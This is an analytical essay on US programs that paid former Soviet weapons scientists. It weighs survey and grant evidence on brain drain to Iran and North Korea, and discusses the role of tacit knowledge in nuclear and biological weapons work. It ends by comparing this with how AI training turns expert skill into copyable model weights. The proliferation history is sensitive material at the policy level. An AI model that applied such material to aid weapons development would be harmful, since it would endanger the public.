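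The State Department used a different measure, the number of institutes that no longer needed its help. Officials could at least use it to tell when to stop. It was also closer to the programs' premise that experts would sell their knowledge because they were poor. But Stratford admitted that even if every institute became self-supporting, he could not guarantee that two or three scientists from one of them would not take a job in Iran.

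Measuring the programs by the number of people engaged also affected whom they paid, because it gave officials a reason to look for people who were easy to engage. According to Weiner's article for the Arms Control Association, these were often younger experts with skills that suited the new economy. They liked short research projects with foreigners and expected to keep their jobs in the Russian weapons complex, so they posed little risk. Older specialists, who had lost the most when the Soviet Union collapsed, were harder to place because they had few skills that private employers wanted.

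### Weiner's explanation

Weiner puts most of the blame on the American government. Congress never settled whether the programs were defense spending or charity for a former enemy, and it attached conditions to the money that made the work harder. She considers the bureaucracies a bigger problem, because the departments of Defense, Energy and State each defined the task, carried it out and measured success in ways that suited their own needs. She argues that even with full Russian cooperation, a much larger budget and no dispute over whether the programs were charity, the United States would still have lagged in creating jobs for the experts.

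Her article for the Arms Control Association describes how the Defense Department chose American business partners for its own effort to convert weapons plants. It followed its usual rules, which favored the lowest bidder, and the winners often knew nothing about Russia or converting a defense plant. Many of them made simple consumer goods, although the Russians had been promised high technology, and one scientist compared this to asking the nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos to make baby diapers.

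The State Department, whose ordinary business is diplomacy, concentrated more on keeping the ISTC's funders in agreement than on finding the scientists most likely to sell their expertise or the projects most likely to make money. In the late 1990s the ISTC created "partner" projects, which were supposed to lead to jobs. More than 90% of the money for them came from other American government agencies, most of which wanted short research contracts.

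The Department of Energy's national laboratories were independent enough to pursue their own preferences. Staff at the seven smaller laboratories complained about the "three gorillas", Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which accused the "seven dwarfs" of joining IPP to increase their budgets. The laboratories also ignored requests from headquarters for better records, which is one reason the program could not prove what it had achieved. The 1999 audit found that 63% of the money from IPP's early years was spent in the United States and never reached Russia.

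The programs hardly coordinated with one another. Apart from some cooperation on biological weapons, they never drew up a common list of priority experts or institutes. Several teams would ask to visit the same secret site, which strengthened Russian suspicions that the Americans had come to spy. As Russian officials became less cooperative, new jobs became harder to create, and the shortage made the visits look even more suspicious.

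These criticisms are persuasive about waste and missed opportunities, but less so as an explanation of why so few jobs appeared, because Russia in the 1990s was a terrible place to create them. Kramer blamed corruption, government interference and the lack of private investment, and noted that foreign companies were putting almost nothing into Russian science. In March 2001 a leading American expert on the ISTC thought that only five of its current projects had any hope of commercial success, and none had yet reached the market. Kramer and Weiner agree that the programs failed to move many experts into new careers. But better-run programs would have faced the same economy, and if Kramer is right about the scale of the problem, Weiner's reforms would not have changed the result much.

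Both also judge the programs mainly by the jobs they created, which is a stricter test than whether anyone sold weapons expertise. A scientist who lived on short grants for three years and then returned to full-time weapons work counts as a failure by that test, even if the grants served containment by keeping the scientist from accepting a foreign offer.

Weiner grants the programs two successes. The first is that in the worst years, some weapons scientists had an income only or mostly because of American funding. This is close to what Alessi and Lehman had claimed for the ISTC, but Weiner does not say that the income prevented a sale. The second is that the programs made the United States work more closely with Russia and the other successor states than its leaders would otherwise have chosen to. She thinks this was very important for American security, although the relationship was showing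 strain by 2002 or 2003.

### How the payments ended

By 2007 the original reason for the payments was fading. A senior official at Russia's atomic energy agency told GAO that IPP was no longer relevant, because Russia's economy was strong and its scientists no longer posed a risk. The Department of Energy had no plan for ending the program and was having trouble spending the program's money. That September, about $30 million was unspent, more than the $28 million Congress had provided for the whole year. The department had also extended IPP to Iraq and Libya.

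The State Department identified about 200 priority institutes in the former Soviet states, judged that many could already support themselves, and planned to "graduate" about 20 a year from regular American funding until 2012. Its criteria included whether an institute paid salaries regularly and could attract money from elsewhere. The two departments applied different standards, and GAO found IPP supporting 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department had already graduated. Stratford told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the State Department also sometimes funded graduated institutes where it still saw a risk.

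Two months after the hearing, the Department of Energy proposed to wind down every IPP project that did not involve a high-risk institute by the end of fiscal year 2010 and to ask Russia to share the cost of the rest. Congress stopped funding IPP's successor a few years later.

Relations with Moscow were already difficult. Stratford described a dispute over the ISTC in which the Russians objected to the appointment of a finance officer and claimed a right to know what the United States paid the people it sent there. In 2010 Russia announced that it would leave the center.

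The United States backed the Ukrainian center, which it had helped to found more than thirty years earlier, until President Trump ordered a withdrawal in January 2026. The order did not cover the ISTC, which now operates without Russia, where most of the experts it was created for lived.

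## Whether payment changed what the scientists did

None of the programs had measured whether a payment made an expert less likely to sell weapons expertise. The closest measure is in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), for which Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, asked Russian scientists whether they would consider working in a country that was seeking such weapons. In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, Ball and Gerber wrote that they had seen no evidence that the programs were effective.

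### The survey

In 2002 and 2003, Ball and Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes, so the survey excluded the nuclear weapons laboratories and covered scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons. The State Department funded the survey through its ISTC program to find out whether its grants worked. Ball's laboratory had taken part in IPP, so both it and the State Department had a stake in the results.

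According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, half of the respondents had received a Western grant, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied. About 21% of all respondents said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12% among grant recipients and 25% among everyone else. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

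These percentages are slightly inconsistent. If half of the sample had grants, 12% and 25% average to 18.5%, and an overall figure of 21% would require about 30% of the scientists without grants to be willing. Perhaps the two group figures come from a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex and other differences, while the 21% is a simple count. The discrepancy is too small to cast doubt on the finding that grant recipients were less willing.

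If the grants caused the whole 13-point gap, about every eight grants would leave one fewer scientist willing to go. With some 300 people in each group, sampling error alone means the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 19 points, and the number of grants from about five to 15. The real range is probably wider, since colleagues at the same institute tend to think alike. The average participant in ISTC projects worked 59 paid days in 2000, which at $21 a day comes to about $1,240. Eight such grants would have cost about $10,000 a year in pay.

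That would be cheap if every willing scientist were about to leave, but the survey asked only what people would consider. Some may have pictured a university post in Damascus, with no weapons involved. The number of sales the grants prevented therefore depends on one more term:

*sales prevented = people paid × 0.13 × share of willing scientists who would actually sell*

The ISTC paid 21,275 people in 2000. If one willing scientist in ten would have sold weapons expertise, the grants prevented about 277 sales. If the share was one in a hundred, they prevented about 28, and if it was one in a thousand, about three. The low end looks more realistic. If 21% of Schweitzer's 60,000 core specialists were willing to go, that would be 12,600 people, but reported moves number in the dozens at most. Either very few of the willing specialists went, or most of those who did went unnoticed.

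### Whether the grants caused the gap

Scientists and funders both influenced who received grants. Scientists chose whether to apply, and those who did probably had more foreign contacts and better prospects in civilian research than those who did not. They might have had little interest in working for North Korea even without the money. American reviewers turned down institutes that worked with Iranian scientists in sensitive fields, so recipients as a group would have looked less willing to work for such countries even if the payments had changed nobody's mind. Scientists who hoped for another Western grant also had a reason to give reassuring answers to a Western-funded survey.

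Two of the survey's comparisons partly answer these doubts. Recipients of Western grants were also less willing to go than scientists who had only Russian grants, so the gap is not just a difference between people who can win grants and people who cannot. The unsuccessful applicants could have served as a control group, because they had also wanted Western money, but there were only about 72 of them. If a quarter were willing to go, that is 18 people, which is too few to show much. Being rejected might also have made some of them more willing to look elsewhere.

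Older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing than others. Ordinary emigration shows a similar pattern. Ganguli, in *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, compared more than 15,000 Russian scientists and found that those who left for the West were younger, more often men, and more productive. Ball and Gerber may therefore have partly measured willingness to move anywhere that offered a laboratory and a salary.

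Scientists who had done weapons research were neither more nor less willing to go than those who had not. The survey therefore offers no reassurance that the willing 21% were mostly civilians with little to sell, or that years of secret work had made people more cautious. The result also matters for judging the programs, because a grant that makes a civilian chemist less willing to move to Iran counts as much toward the 13 points as one that has the same effect on a weapons chemist, but only the second grant helps keep weapons expertise from spreading.

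The finding is less secure for nuclear weapons designers, since none of them took part in Ball's survey. Tikhonov's survey, which the Carnegie Endowment's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001) introduced, did include the nuclear cities. Its figure for missile staff willing to work in another country's military complex was also 21%, although its question was blunter. But Ball believed her survey was the first to systematically compare people inside the American programs with people outside them, so there is no similar test for the nuclear laboratories.

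A grant might have changed more scientists' minds in 1995 than in 2002, by which time Russia's economy was growing and most institutes were paying salaries again.

### A better test on civilian scientists

The emergency grants from George Soros's International Science Foundation allow a much cleaner comparison, because they followed a simple rule. Scientists who applied in 1993 got $500, roughly a year's salary, if they had published three articles in recognized journals since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) compared scientists just on either side of that line. For example, a scientist who had published the first of three articles in 1987 instead of 1988 had only two that counted, and so did not qualify. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so later differences between them probably came from the money.

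Many eligible scientists never applied, and meeting the eligibility cutoff raised the share who got a grant by only about 15 percentage points. Ganguli therefore scaled up the differences between scientists on either side of the cutoff to estimate the grant's effect on recipients. By this estimate, a grant added about 1.9 publications in the four years from 1994, from a baseline of 1.7. It also raised the share of scientists still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points, from a baseline of about half. The published version, Ganguli (2017), finds that the grants kept people in science and that the effects lasted.

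Ganguli found much weaker results for emigration, with no significant effect overall. Among Moscow scientists who went on publishing, the grant cut emigration by 32 percentage points, perhaps because people in the capital had more opportunities to leave. A second grant, $1,000 for the research teams of the top applicants, seems to have made emigration easier by keeping the team leader productive enough to interest foreign employers. The scaling makes all these estimates imprecise, and the team result rests on matching similar scientists rather than on the eligibility rule.

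Ganguli's study is strong evidence that small payments can keep scientists working in their field, which was the most immediate aim of redirection. It is weaker evidence that the payments also kept them in the country. The study covered civilian researchers, and Ganguli counted them as emigrants when one of their papers listed a foreign address. A biologist working secretly in Tehran would not have published from there, and so would have looked like someone who had given up science.

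### Recorded approaches and moves

The public record of approaches, moves and help given abroad is thin, and the quality of the evidence varies a great deal.

| Case | Where the report comes from | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missile experts stopped on their way to North Korea, 1992 | Action by Russian authorities | Strong for the attempt |
| Igor Domaradskij's offers to China and Kalmykia, 1992 and 1993 | His own memoir | Strong for the offers; no sale followed |
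| Missile company staff sent to Iran on false papers, made public in 1998 | Russia's security service | Strong for the trips; little on the work |
| Iranian approaches to biologists, 1997 and 1998 | Several Russian scientists, one of them named | Fairly strong |
| At least five biologists working in Iran | Colleagues, through one newspaper | Weak to fair |
| Vyacheslav Danilenko's work in Iran | The International Atomic Energy Agency, on an expert whom others named | Fair for the help; he denies it |
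| Russian biologists on Iranian contracts, 1999 | An Iranian opposition group | Weak |
| Ukrainian experts at a North Korean missile launch, 1998 | Unnamed Chinese sources | Weak |

The best-documented attempts to sell expertise took place before the ISTC made its first grant. One was the Miass missile experts' attempt to reach North Korea, which Pikayev and Wolfsthal recount in their introduction to Tikhonov. Domaradskij, a former director of the biological weapons institute at Obolensk, was desperate for work and approached the Chinese Embassy in Moscow in March 1992. The following year he approached the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia. He apparently got no answer from either, according to Tucker's article in Issues in Science and Technology. Few people would invent a story like that about themselves. His case shows that even a senior scientist could look for a buyer and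 fail to find one.

The case of the false papers is different because the experts' own employers arranged the trips. In July 1998 the Russian Federal Security Service admitted that two companies specializing in air-defense missiles had sent staff to Iran with forged documents to get around travel restrictions (Parrish and Robinson, *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, 2000). A grant to an individual engineer would hardly have prevented this, since the company stood to profit and the engineer could have gone on the employer's orders.

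Iran's recruitment of biologists is the most frequently cited case. Many of the first contacts came from Mehdi Rezayat, a pharmacologist who claimed to advise Iran's president. Iranian delegations usually asked about scientific exchanges or business, but two Russian scientists said they had received explicit invitations to help develop biological weapons. Valeriy Lipkin, deputy director of a Moscow institute, described tempting offers to work temporarily in Tehran and said his institute had refused. Scientists rejected most of Iran's offers.

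The number who accepted is far less certain. Tucker, Tucker and Vogel, and Schweitzer all describe the recruiting, but they appear to rely on the same *New York Times* investigation for their information about who went, so they count as one source. Tucker says at least five colleagues had gone to work in Iran, while Schweitzer says two interviewees knew a half-dozen who had traveled there. Those who traveled might have gone to give a lecture, negotiate or take a job.

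Other reports about Iran are harder to rely on. The Moscow newspaper *Kommersant* reported in January 1999 that the director of a Russian plant disease institute had led a delegation to Tehran the year before and passed on information about attacking crops. That same month the National Council of Resistance, which opposed the Iranian government and had reason to make its program look dangerous, said that a general, whom it named, had recruited several Russian scientists, some for a year. When Schweitzer raised American concerns in Tehran, well-informed Iranian acquaintances, who had their own reasons to dismiss those concerns, told him that Washington was paranoid.

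Shalkovskyi's thesis, *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* (2002), reviewed the open literature on chemical and biological experts and concluded that brain drain had happened "to a very limited degree", with Iran and Syria hiring some people. It drew on newspapers, journals and websites, so it does not independently confirm the press reports.

The Danilenko case surfaced in 2011, when the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that an outside expert had given Iran important technical help with its nuclear program. Weiner wrote in *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (The Diplomat, 2011) that other sources identified the expert as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for three decades at one of the two main Soviet nuclear weapons design institutes. Danilenko denied helping the program and said his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The agency's finding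 is good evidence that somebody helped Iran, but that person's identity and intentions remain in dispute.

If the identification is right, this was the most serious known transfer of nuclear expertise from the old Soviet laboratories, and the American programs would have missed it. Weiner points out that the programs dealt only with experts whom an institute still employed, and Danilenko had left his institute in 1989, before the Soviet Union collapsed. Schweitzer thought that people who had already left their institutes posed a special problem, and reported that Chinese aerospace organizations had recruited retired weapons experts in the Urals.

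Schweitzer also found a recruiter's leaflet in Russia in 1993. In it, a Hong Kong company that had arranged arms shipments to China claimed to have files on hundreds of former Soviet rocket, missile and nuclear weapons experts who were ready to work abroad. Six years later he still did not know whether anyone had hired them. He cited a count of 4,084 Russian researchers on temporary assignments abroad in 1996 and guessed that several hundred were in countries that worried the West. The published figures grouped those countries under "other". Most of the researchers may have been doing ordinary science.

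### Training students at home

An expert can teach foreign students without leaving home, changing jobs or feeling guilty, and perhaps without breaking any law. Parrish and Robinson called this "brain drain through training" and thought it had become a bigger part of the problem by 2000. Their main example was the Baltic State Technical University in St. Petersburg. The United States complained repeatedly that Iranian students were learning missile technology there, and the Russian government closed the course in July 1998, citing national security. The closure is good evidence that the course existed and that the government came to see it as dangerous, but it doesn't show what the students later built.

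Western sources made the same accusation about Bauman Moscow State Technical University. Staff from a nonproliferation research center spoke with its faculty in September 1999 and found their grasp of the subject weak. Nuclear training could also be part of an official sale. Zinberg (1995), in *The Missing Link?*, reported that Russia had agreed to sell Iran at least two power reactors and that 150 Iranians were due to study nuclear engineering in Russia.

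The grants were badly suited to stopping any of this. A professor could work on an ISTC project for part of the year and teach Iranian students for the rest. Parrish and Robinson noted that the programs did not appear to have targeted technical universities. Training is also hard to capture in a count of departures, because the professor stays and the students go home when the course ends.

### Why so few experts are known to have left

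The early years are the best evidence that grants were not the main reason scientists stayed. Salaries collapsed in 1992, and the ISTC did not open until March 1994. If Western money had been keeping the experts from leaving, the wave of departures should have come in between. Journalists predicted a mass exodus, but it never happened. Some experts did have other Western money, including Soros's grants and contracts with Los Alamos, but these reached only part of the weapons workforce.

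One could answer that hope, rather than grants, kept scientists from taking their expertise abroad in those years. Weapons experts, like the officials, had expected a quick recovery, and Baker had already promised help. As that hope faded, the grants may have become more important. In 2000, Parrish and Robinson attributed the lack of confirmed large-scale brain drain at least partly to the science centers and IPP, though ISTC officials admitted this was hard to prove.

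Border controls explain some of the rest. They stopped the group from Miass, and most of Ball and Gerber's respondents approved of restrictions on weapons researchers working abroad. But in 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress, described border policing in the former Soviet states as inadequate. Eisner, in *U.S. Could Benefit Greatly From Aiding Ex-Soviet Scientists*, described scientists from classified military research who were already in the United States and looking for work. About 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated by 1999, according to a Pentagon official whom Tucker quotes, and no one knew how many had gone to countries seeking biological weapons. If 300 could leave, controls alone cannot explain why so few seem to have reached Tehran.

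Many Russian scientists emigrated, although Tucker thought that few Russians wanted to leave their family and friends to live in an alien culture, even for more money. *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (Ganguli, 2014) cites census estimates that close to 10,000 scientists and engineers moved to the United States in the 1990s. Zinberg gives a Russian ministry's estimate that 90,000 scientists left in 1991 alone, 45% of them for Israel, 38% for Germany and 12% for the United States. That total is hard to believe, because 12% of it is more than the census estimate for the United States over the whole decade. But if the shares are roughly right, no more than about 4% went anywhere outside those three countries and Eastern Europe.

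The scientists who left were therefore more reluctant to work in certain countries than to emigrate. Loyalty to Russia and conscience could each explain some of that reluctance. Ball and Gerber's respondents expressed a strong sense of moral responsibility for how others used their research. But the West also had more to offer scientists, and may have hired many whom Iran might otherwise have recruited. The young men most willing to consider a job in Iran or North Korea were also the most likely to find one in Boston or Tel Aviv. Jobs in the West may have kept more expertise from countries like Iran than the grants did, though the departures did some harm to Russian science.

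Demand may also have been weaker than Western governments feared. Nobody seems to have wanted Domaradskij, and in 1992 the deputy director of Chelyabinsk-70 knew of no foreign offers to anyone at his laboratory. Governments that wanted Soviet technology could often deal with companies and ministries instead of individuals, which may have suited them better if a lone expert was of little use without colleagues and equipment. UN inspectors in Iraq found a document describing negotiations with an official Russian delegation that led to a 1995 deal for a large fermentation vessel, though it is unclear whether the Russians delivered it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia as Rogue Proliferator* (2000) argued that Russia was spreading weapons technology as a matter of policy. That is an overstatement, because the Russian government also stopped flights and closed courses, but when the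 state did approve a sale, paying individual scientists would not have prevented it.

Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), in a briefing for the RAND Corporation, also thought that simple supply and demand was the wrong model. They argued that barriers and disincentives had kept the number of cases low, and that the danger extended to technicians, retirees and support staff. Their argument seems right, but it groups together causes that call for different policies. If travel bans were the main reason, governments should pay for border guards, but if scientists simply disliked the customers, paying the scientists may have made little difference.

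Finally, there may have been more sales of expertise than anyone detected. Zinberg wrote in 1995 that the United States and Russia were monitoring the whereabouts of only several hundred nuclear scientists, out of at least 2,000 with relevant skills. The number of cases found can depend heavily on the effort to detect them, as it did with smuggled nuclear material. Russian experts estimated that customs officers caught about five illegal shipments of radioactive or nuclear material in 1995. In 1998, after the United States had helped pay for detectors, they caught about 100. Customs officials attributed the rise to the equipment, which could not detect expertise passed on in conversation or by fax.

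These explanations predict different things, so better records could help distinguish between them. If travel bans were decisive, departures should have risen as people's five-year restrictions expired, and experts who had never held a clearance should have left for the same countries more often than those who had. If loyalty or distaste was decisive, there should be many refused offers, including refusals by people who had no grant and were free to travel. If weak demand was decisive, there should be few offers of any kind. The best place to count offers is in the recruiting governments' files, which would also reveal sales that outsiders missed.

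To isolate the effect of the grants, researchers would need to follow similar scientists with and without them. The ISTC has much of the information this would require. By October 1999 it had registered 1,920 proposals and funded 835, and a typical proposal listed the participating scientists by name. In March 2001 alone, 61 proposals met the State Department's criteria but got no American money. The scientists named in them would be a much better comparison group than people who never applied, because they had wanted the grants and passed the same review.

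Even that study might fail, because sales of weapons expertise were so rare. Suppose grants cut the chance of a scientist selling expertise from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to trace about 23,000 scientists with grants and as many without, and the ISTC had paid only about 24,000 people by late 1999. If sales were any rarer, even a complete record of where everyone went would probably not have shown whether the grants worked.

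## Whether expertise works apart from the people who hold it

Sales of weapons expertise may have been rare partly because buyers got so little for their money. Several researchers who have studied weapons programs argue that a weapon is the work of a large team, and that much of the team's ability stays behind when one member leaves. If they are right, people who were alarmed in 1992 overestimated the danger of a single scientist being recruited. The argument also matters for AI, because a model is supposed to let people use expertise without an expert present.

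### Why weapons skill travels badly

The best-known version of the argument is a 1995 article on nuclear weapons design by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). MacKenzie and Spinardi contrast tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so can copy in documents or computer files. A tacit skill can disappear if no one practices it for a generation.

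Los Alamos needed far more people than its founders expected. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The main ideas in nuclear physics were in place by early 1943, and many of the extra people worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

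Later designers had much more written down, and by the 1980s they had computer programs of up to a million lines. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories, who insisted that the programs did not replace judgment. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured result came within 25% of it. A newcomer trained in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic". By another estimate from the interviews, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

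These witnesses had a stake in the matter. A ban on nuclear testing was under discussion, and designers who opposed it could argue that only people with test experience could look after the arsenal. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded this but noted that the minority of laboratory staff who supported a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

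The Soviet bomb program came close to testing whether documents are enough without the people who did the work. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb, and the program's leaders decided to copy it, although nobody on their team had worked on the original. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the American project. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said his scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had people as well as knowledge, since more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but it still took five years to build a bomb and ended up with a different design.

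The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because each country also had to produce the nuclear material, and did so while the designers were at work:

*time to first test = the longer of (time to produce the material, time to design the weapon)*

The four years the Soviets took are therefore only an upper limit on how long the design took. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that they cannot separate the two. Khariton's remark has a similar weakness, since a team working for Stalin from stolen plans would probably have rechecked every calculation even if it had understood the plans perfectly. Pakistan is a better case, because the reported delay was in the design work. American officials said that China had handed over a complete, proven design. One of them remarked that a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try," and the officials said the Pakistanis still needed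 several years to master it.

Written instructions were not enough to transfer production of the Soviet anthrax weapon to a new plant, even though the people who supplied them wanted the plant to succeed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes how a Russian institute designed the weapon and sent it to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The plant received extensive written procedures and samples but took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not close the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years, and the product differed from the original. Tucker had warned in Issues in Science and Technology that scientists might sell copies of secret documents, and he thought detailed "cookbooks" would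 greatly help a foreign program, but the Stepnogorsk staff needed help in person even with instructions they had received legitimately.

Vogel, in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, also concluded that making such a weapon takes more than money, recipes and equipment. But she studied a former production facility in Kazakhstan, presumably the same one, so the two studies should not count as separate cases.

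Experts in a neighboring civilian field had to learn a great deal too. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described a virology institute that the Soviet Union set up in the 1970s with leading specialists from nearby Novosibirsk. The specialists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with trainers from an existing weapons institute. Veterans of the American program, which had no such trainers, told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough.

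### What one recruit brings

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes personal skill from communal knowledge, which a team builds together and no single member fully has. When the team breaks up, its members keep their skills, but the communal knowledge tends to disappear. A government that hired one bioweapons scientist in 1995 would have gained someone who could do part of the work but might not have known what the other parts involved.

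Experts themselves seem to overlook how much making a weapon depends on other knowledge and other people. An interviewer asked a Russian weapons veteran whether terrorists could make such a weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then had him go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else they would have to know or someone else they would need, and by the end he had changed his mind. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists requirements for nuclear weapons, including physicists, chemists, electronics specialists and institutions able to run a large construction project, and calls the list incomplete.

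Governments seem to have acted as if they understood the limits of a hired expert. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that states with successful nuclear programs had almost never recruited foreigners for any significant part of them. These states sent their own scientists abroad to train, often in civilian laboratories, and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. This gives some support to the idea that few experts sold their skills because few governments wanted to hire them. It also means that Western officials who looked for departing Russians were watching a less common route for spreading expertise than the training of foreigners.

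A recruit could still be valuable to a program that already had a team. Carrigan tells how Iran had the materials to make centrifuges for enriching uranium, but many of the centrifuges went out of balance and disintegrated. The engineers eventually found that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands. Working this out probably took them weeks, and a visitor with centrifuge experience might have told them on the first day. So the argument about tacit knowledge is a better reason to doubt that one expert could start a weapons program than to doubt that one could speed up an existing program.

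### How the line between tacit and written knowledge moves

Ahmad Shariati, a physicist in Tehran, answered Carrigan with her own example in *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"* (2008). Shariati pointed out that once she had published the story about the bare hands, the tacit knowledge in it became explicit, and anyone could read it. Shariati also argued that the Iranian engineers had not learned it from anybody, and that people who know the basics of science can work out for themselves what others keep secret, if somewhat later.

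MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted much of this in advance. They wrote that the boundary shifts as people systematize tacit skills and build them into machines, which others can then buy. A late starter also knows the task is possible, and can hire people who learned related skills in the nuclear power industry. They could not rule out a cruder weapon that would need less skill. But they thought buying machines could not fully make up for a lack of skilled people, and cited Iraq, which had bought a lot of advanced equipment and was still short of skilled people in 1991.

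Some technologies have become much easier to develop without help from people who have already built them. R. Scott Kemp studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build the basic design of the 1960s without foreign help. Weapon design may also be less of an obstacle than the interviews with designers suggest. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts an American experiment in which the Livermore laboratory chose three young physicists because they lacked knowledge of nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design, but nobody asked them to build it, and most of the trouble that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe arose during construction.

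*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success is a reason not to assume that only institutions can do difficult laboratory work. The case is weaker evidence about biology, where the materials are alive and behave less predictably. It also doesn't show how many other people tried and failed.

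MacKenzie and Spinardi compared tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down. The comparison seems to fit the historical record, in which determined governments usually obtained the weapons they wanted eventually. How much friction remains depends on how much of the skill people have written down or built into a tool, and AI developers have found ways to capture skill without the expert having to explain anything.

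### How expert labor enters a model

In the same article, MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. That was a fair judgment of the "expert systems" of the time, whose builders interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules. The rules left out whatever the specialists could not state. Developers of current models do not need such rules.

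A language model learns from text. It receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then changes the model's weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of repetitions the model predicts well, and it cannot predict the next line of a proof or a repair manual well without picking up some of the method behind it. The text includes finished knowledge and also the kind of troubleshooting that textbooks leave out, such as forum posts in which people describe what went wrong and others suggest why. Most of the experts who wrote this text were writing for other people and received nothing for its use in training.

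Next, specialists write demonstrations, which are good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model on them in much the same way. A small amount of this work can have a large effect. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described how about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked the model's answers. People then preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of an earlier model with 175 billion that had not had this training. The contractors mostly made it easier to use what the smaller model had already learned from text, since they can hardly have taught it enough to account for the difference.

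The rankings in that paper are an example of grading. A specialist compares two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model to give every answer a score, such that

*chance that the specialist prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))*

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A is one point ahead, and about 88% if A is two points ahead. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers with high scores. The specialist never has to give a reason. Someone who could never write the textbook can still say which of two answers is better, so grading can capture some of the judgment that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought would stay in people's heads. But it captures only judgment about things that can be shown on a screen, and if specialists overlook a certain kind of mistake, the model can learn to make it.

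Practice on tasks with checkable answers needs the least from experts, who write the problems and the checks. The model makes many attempts at each problem, a computer checks whether the answer matches or the program passes its tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that this method, without any demonstrations, had raised an early version of its R1 model from about 16% to 71% on a mathematics competition for American high school students. The model may reach an answer by a method that no expert showed it, so some of the skill in a weights file does not come from any particular person.

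Hiring experts for this work has become a business of its own. Mercor, an American recruiting company, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 experts and paid them over $85 an hour on average, for a total of more than $1.5 million a day. Bloomberg reported the same month that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to help train its models to do financial analysis. At $1.5 million a day, Mercor's payments would come to about $550 million a year. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is several times the roughly $70 million a year that the United States spent on the Soviet programs.

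The programs for former Soviet weapons scientists paid them so that their skill would not spread, whereas AI developers pay experts to put their skill into a form that can be copied. An expert still has the skill when a contract to train a model ends, as a scientist did when an ISTC grant ended. But paying the expert for longer would not contain it, because the developer and anyone who obtains the model file already have part of it.

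Most of the people developers hire for this are not weapons experts. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that this lack of weapons expertise offers little protection, because developers have commercial reasons to make their models good at mathematics, programming and science in general. In the process, the models gain some skill that is useful for weapons, even if no customer has asked for it.

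### A scientist and a weights file compared

| Property | Weapons scientist | Weights file |
|---|---|---|
| Use by several employers at once | Possible, but each gets only part of the scientist's time | Each user can run a complete copy |
| Cost of a second copy | Five to ten years to train another nuclear weapons designer | The cost of a download and some storage |
| Consent | The scientist can turn down each new job | The experts behind it agreed once, if at all, and nobody has to agree to a later use |
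| Loyalty | Often strong, to country, colleagues and family | None; a developer can train a model to refuse some requests, but whoever has the file can alter it |
| Aging | Skills fade, and people retire and die | The file does not change, though newer models overtake it |
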